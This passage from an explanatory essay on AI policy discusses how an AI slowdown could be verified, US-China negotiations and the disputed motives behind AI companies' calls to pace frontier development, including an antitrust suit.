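An evaluator could instead tell rivals only whether a company was within an agreed limit, which would reveal very little. This would work best for simple promises such as the 14-day wait, because an evaluator with the right records could see when researchers first used a model. It would work less well for a limit on how far AI may speed up research. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

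### China

The third step in Amodei's plan has produced the least. He welcomes the hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. It could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but neither country would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That lead limits how long American companies could slow down by themselves without falling behind. Lifland thinks that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as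 slowly as possible without losing the race.

An American pause would make American restraint more believable. This would help the talks if the two countries are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken.

### Disputed motives

The simplest explanation for the calls to slow down is that the people making them fear the technology. They may also want relief from competition, as Bueno de Mesquita suggests. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company with no fear of AI could still want that relief, because a slower race would let it spend less on computing power. The antitrust suit accuses the companies of arranging roughly this.

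Another possibility is that the leaders want to protect their position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should police itself.

Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Amodei opposes any federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules in most areas, or that would shield companies from lawsuits if they complied with it. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, supports both positions. A company that wanted a law mainly to protect itself would be more likely to ask for the shield. Altman and Musk also backed the call, although OpenAI had recently fallen behind Anthropic in revenue. Still, all three run large, established companies, and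 expensive safety rules could keep smaller ones out of the market.

The timing of the announcements proves little about motives. Anthropic revealed its training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. A company that cared only about its share price would be unlikely to announce a delay then, but a reputation for caution may also attract customers and staff.

The three motives predict different behaviour in situations that could soon arise:

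| Main motive | Security work unfinished in January, with a rival about to overtake | What the company wants from a law |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the technology | Delays training again | Tests that its own models might fail |
| Relief from competition | Starts training and asks again for a rule that binds everyone | The same limit for all, however strict |
| Protecting a lead | Starts training and loses interest in limits | Costs that smaller rivals can't afford, and protection from lawsuits |

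Even a second delay would leave Anthropic's motive unclear if no rival were close, because Anthropic would then give up much less by waiting. A company can also have all three motives at once, and different executives may have different ones.

Executives' private messages would be better evidence of their motives than public behaviour. If they wrote to one another mainly about runaway agents in the weeks before September 12, fear would look like the main motive. Messages about profit margins and the cost of chips would support the subscribers who are suing. The lawsuit makes it riskier for the companies to coordinate, but if a judge lets it proceed, they may have to hand over those messages, much as Musk's lawsuit made the early OpenAI emails public.
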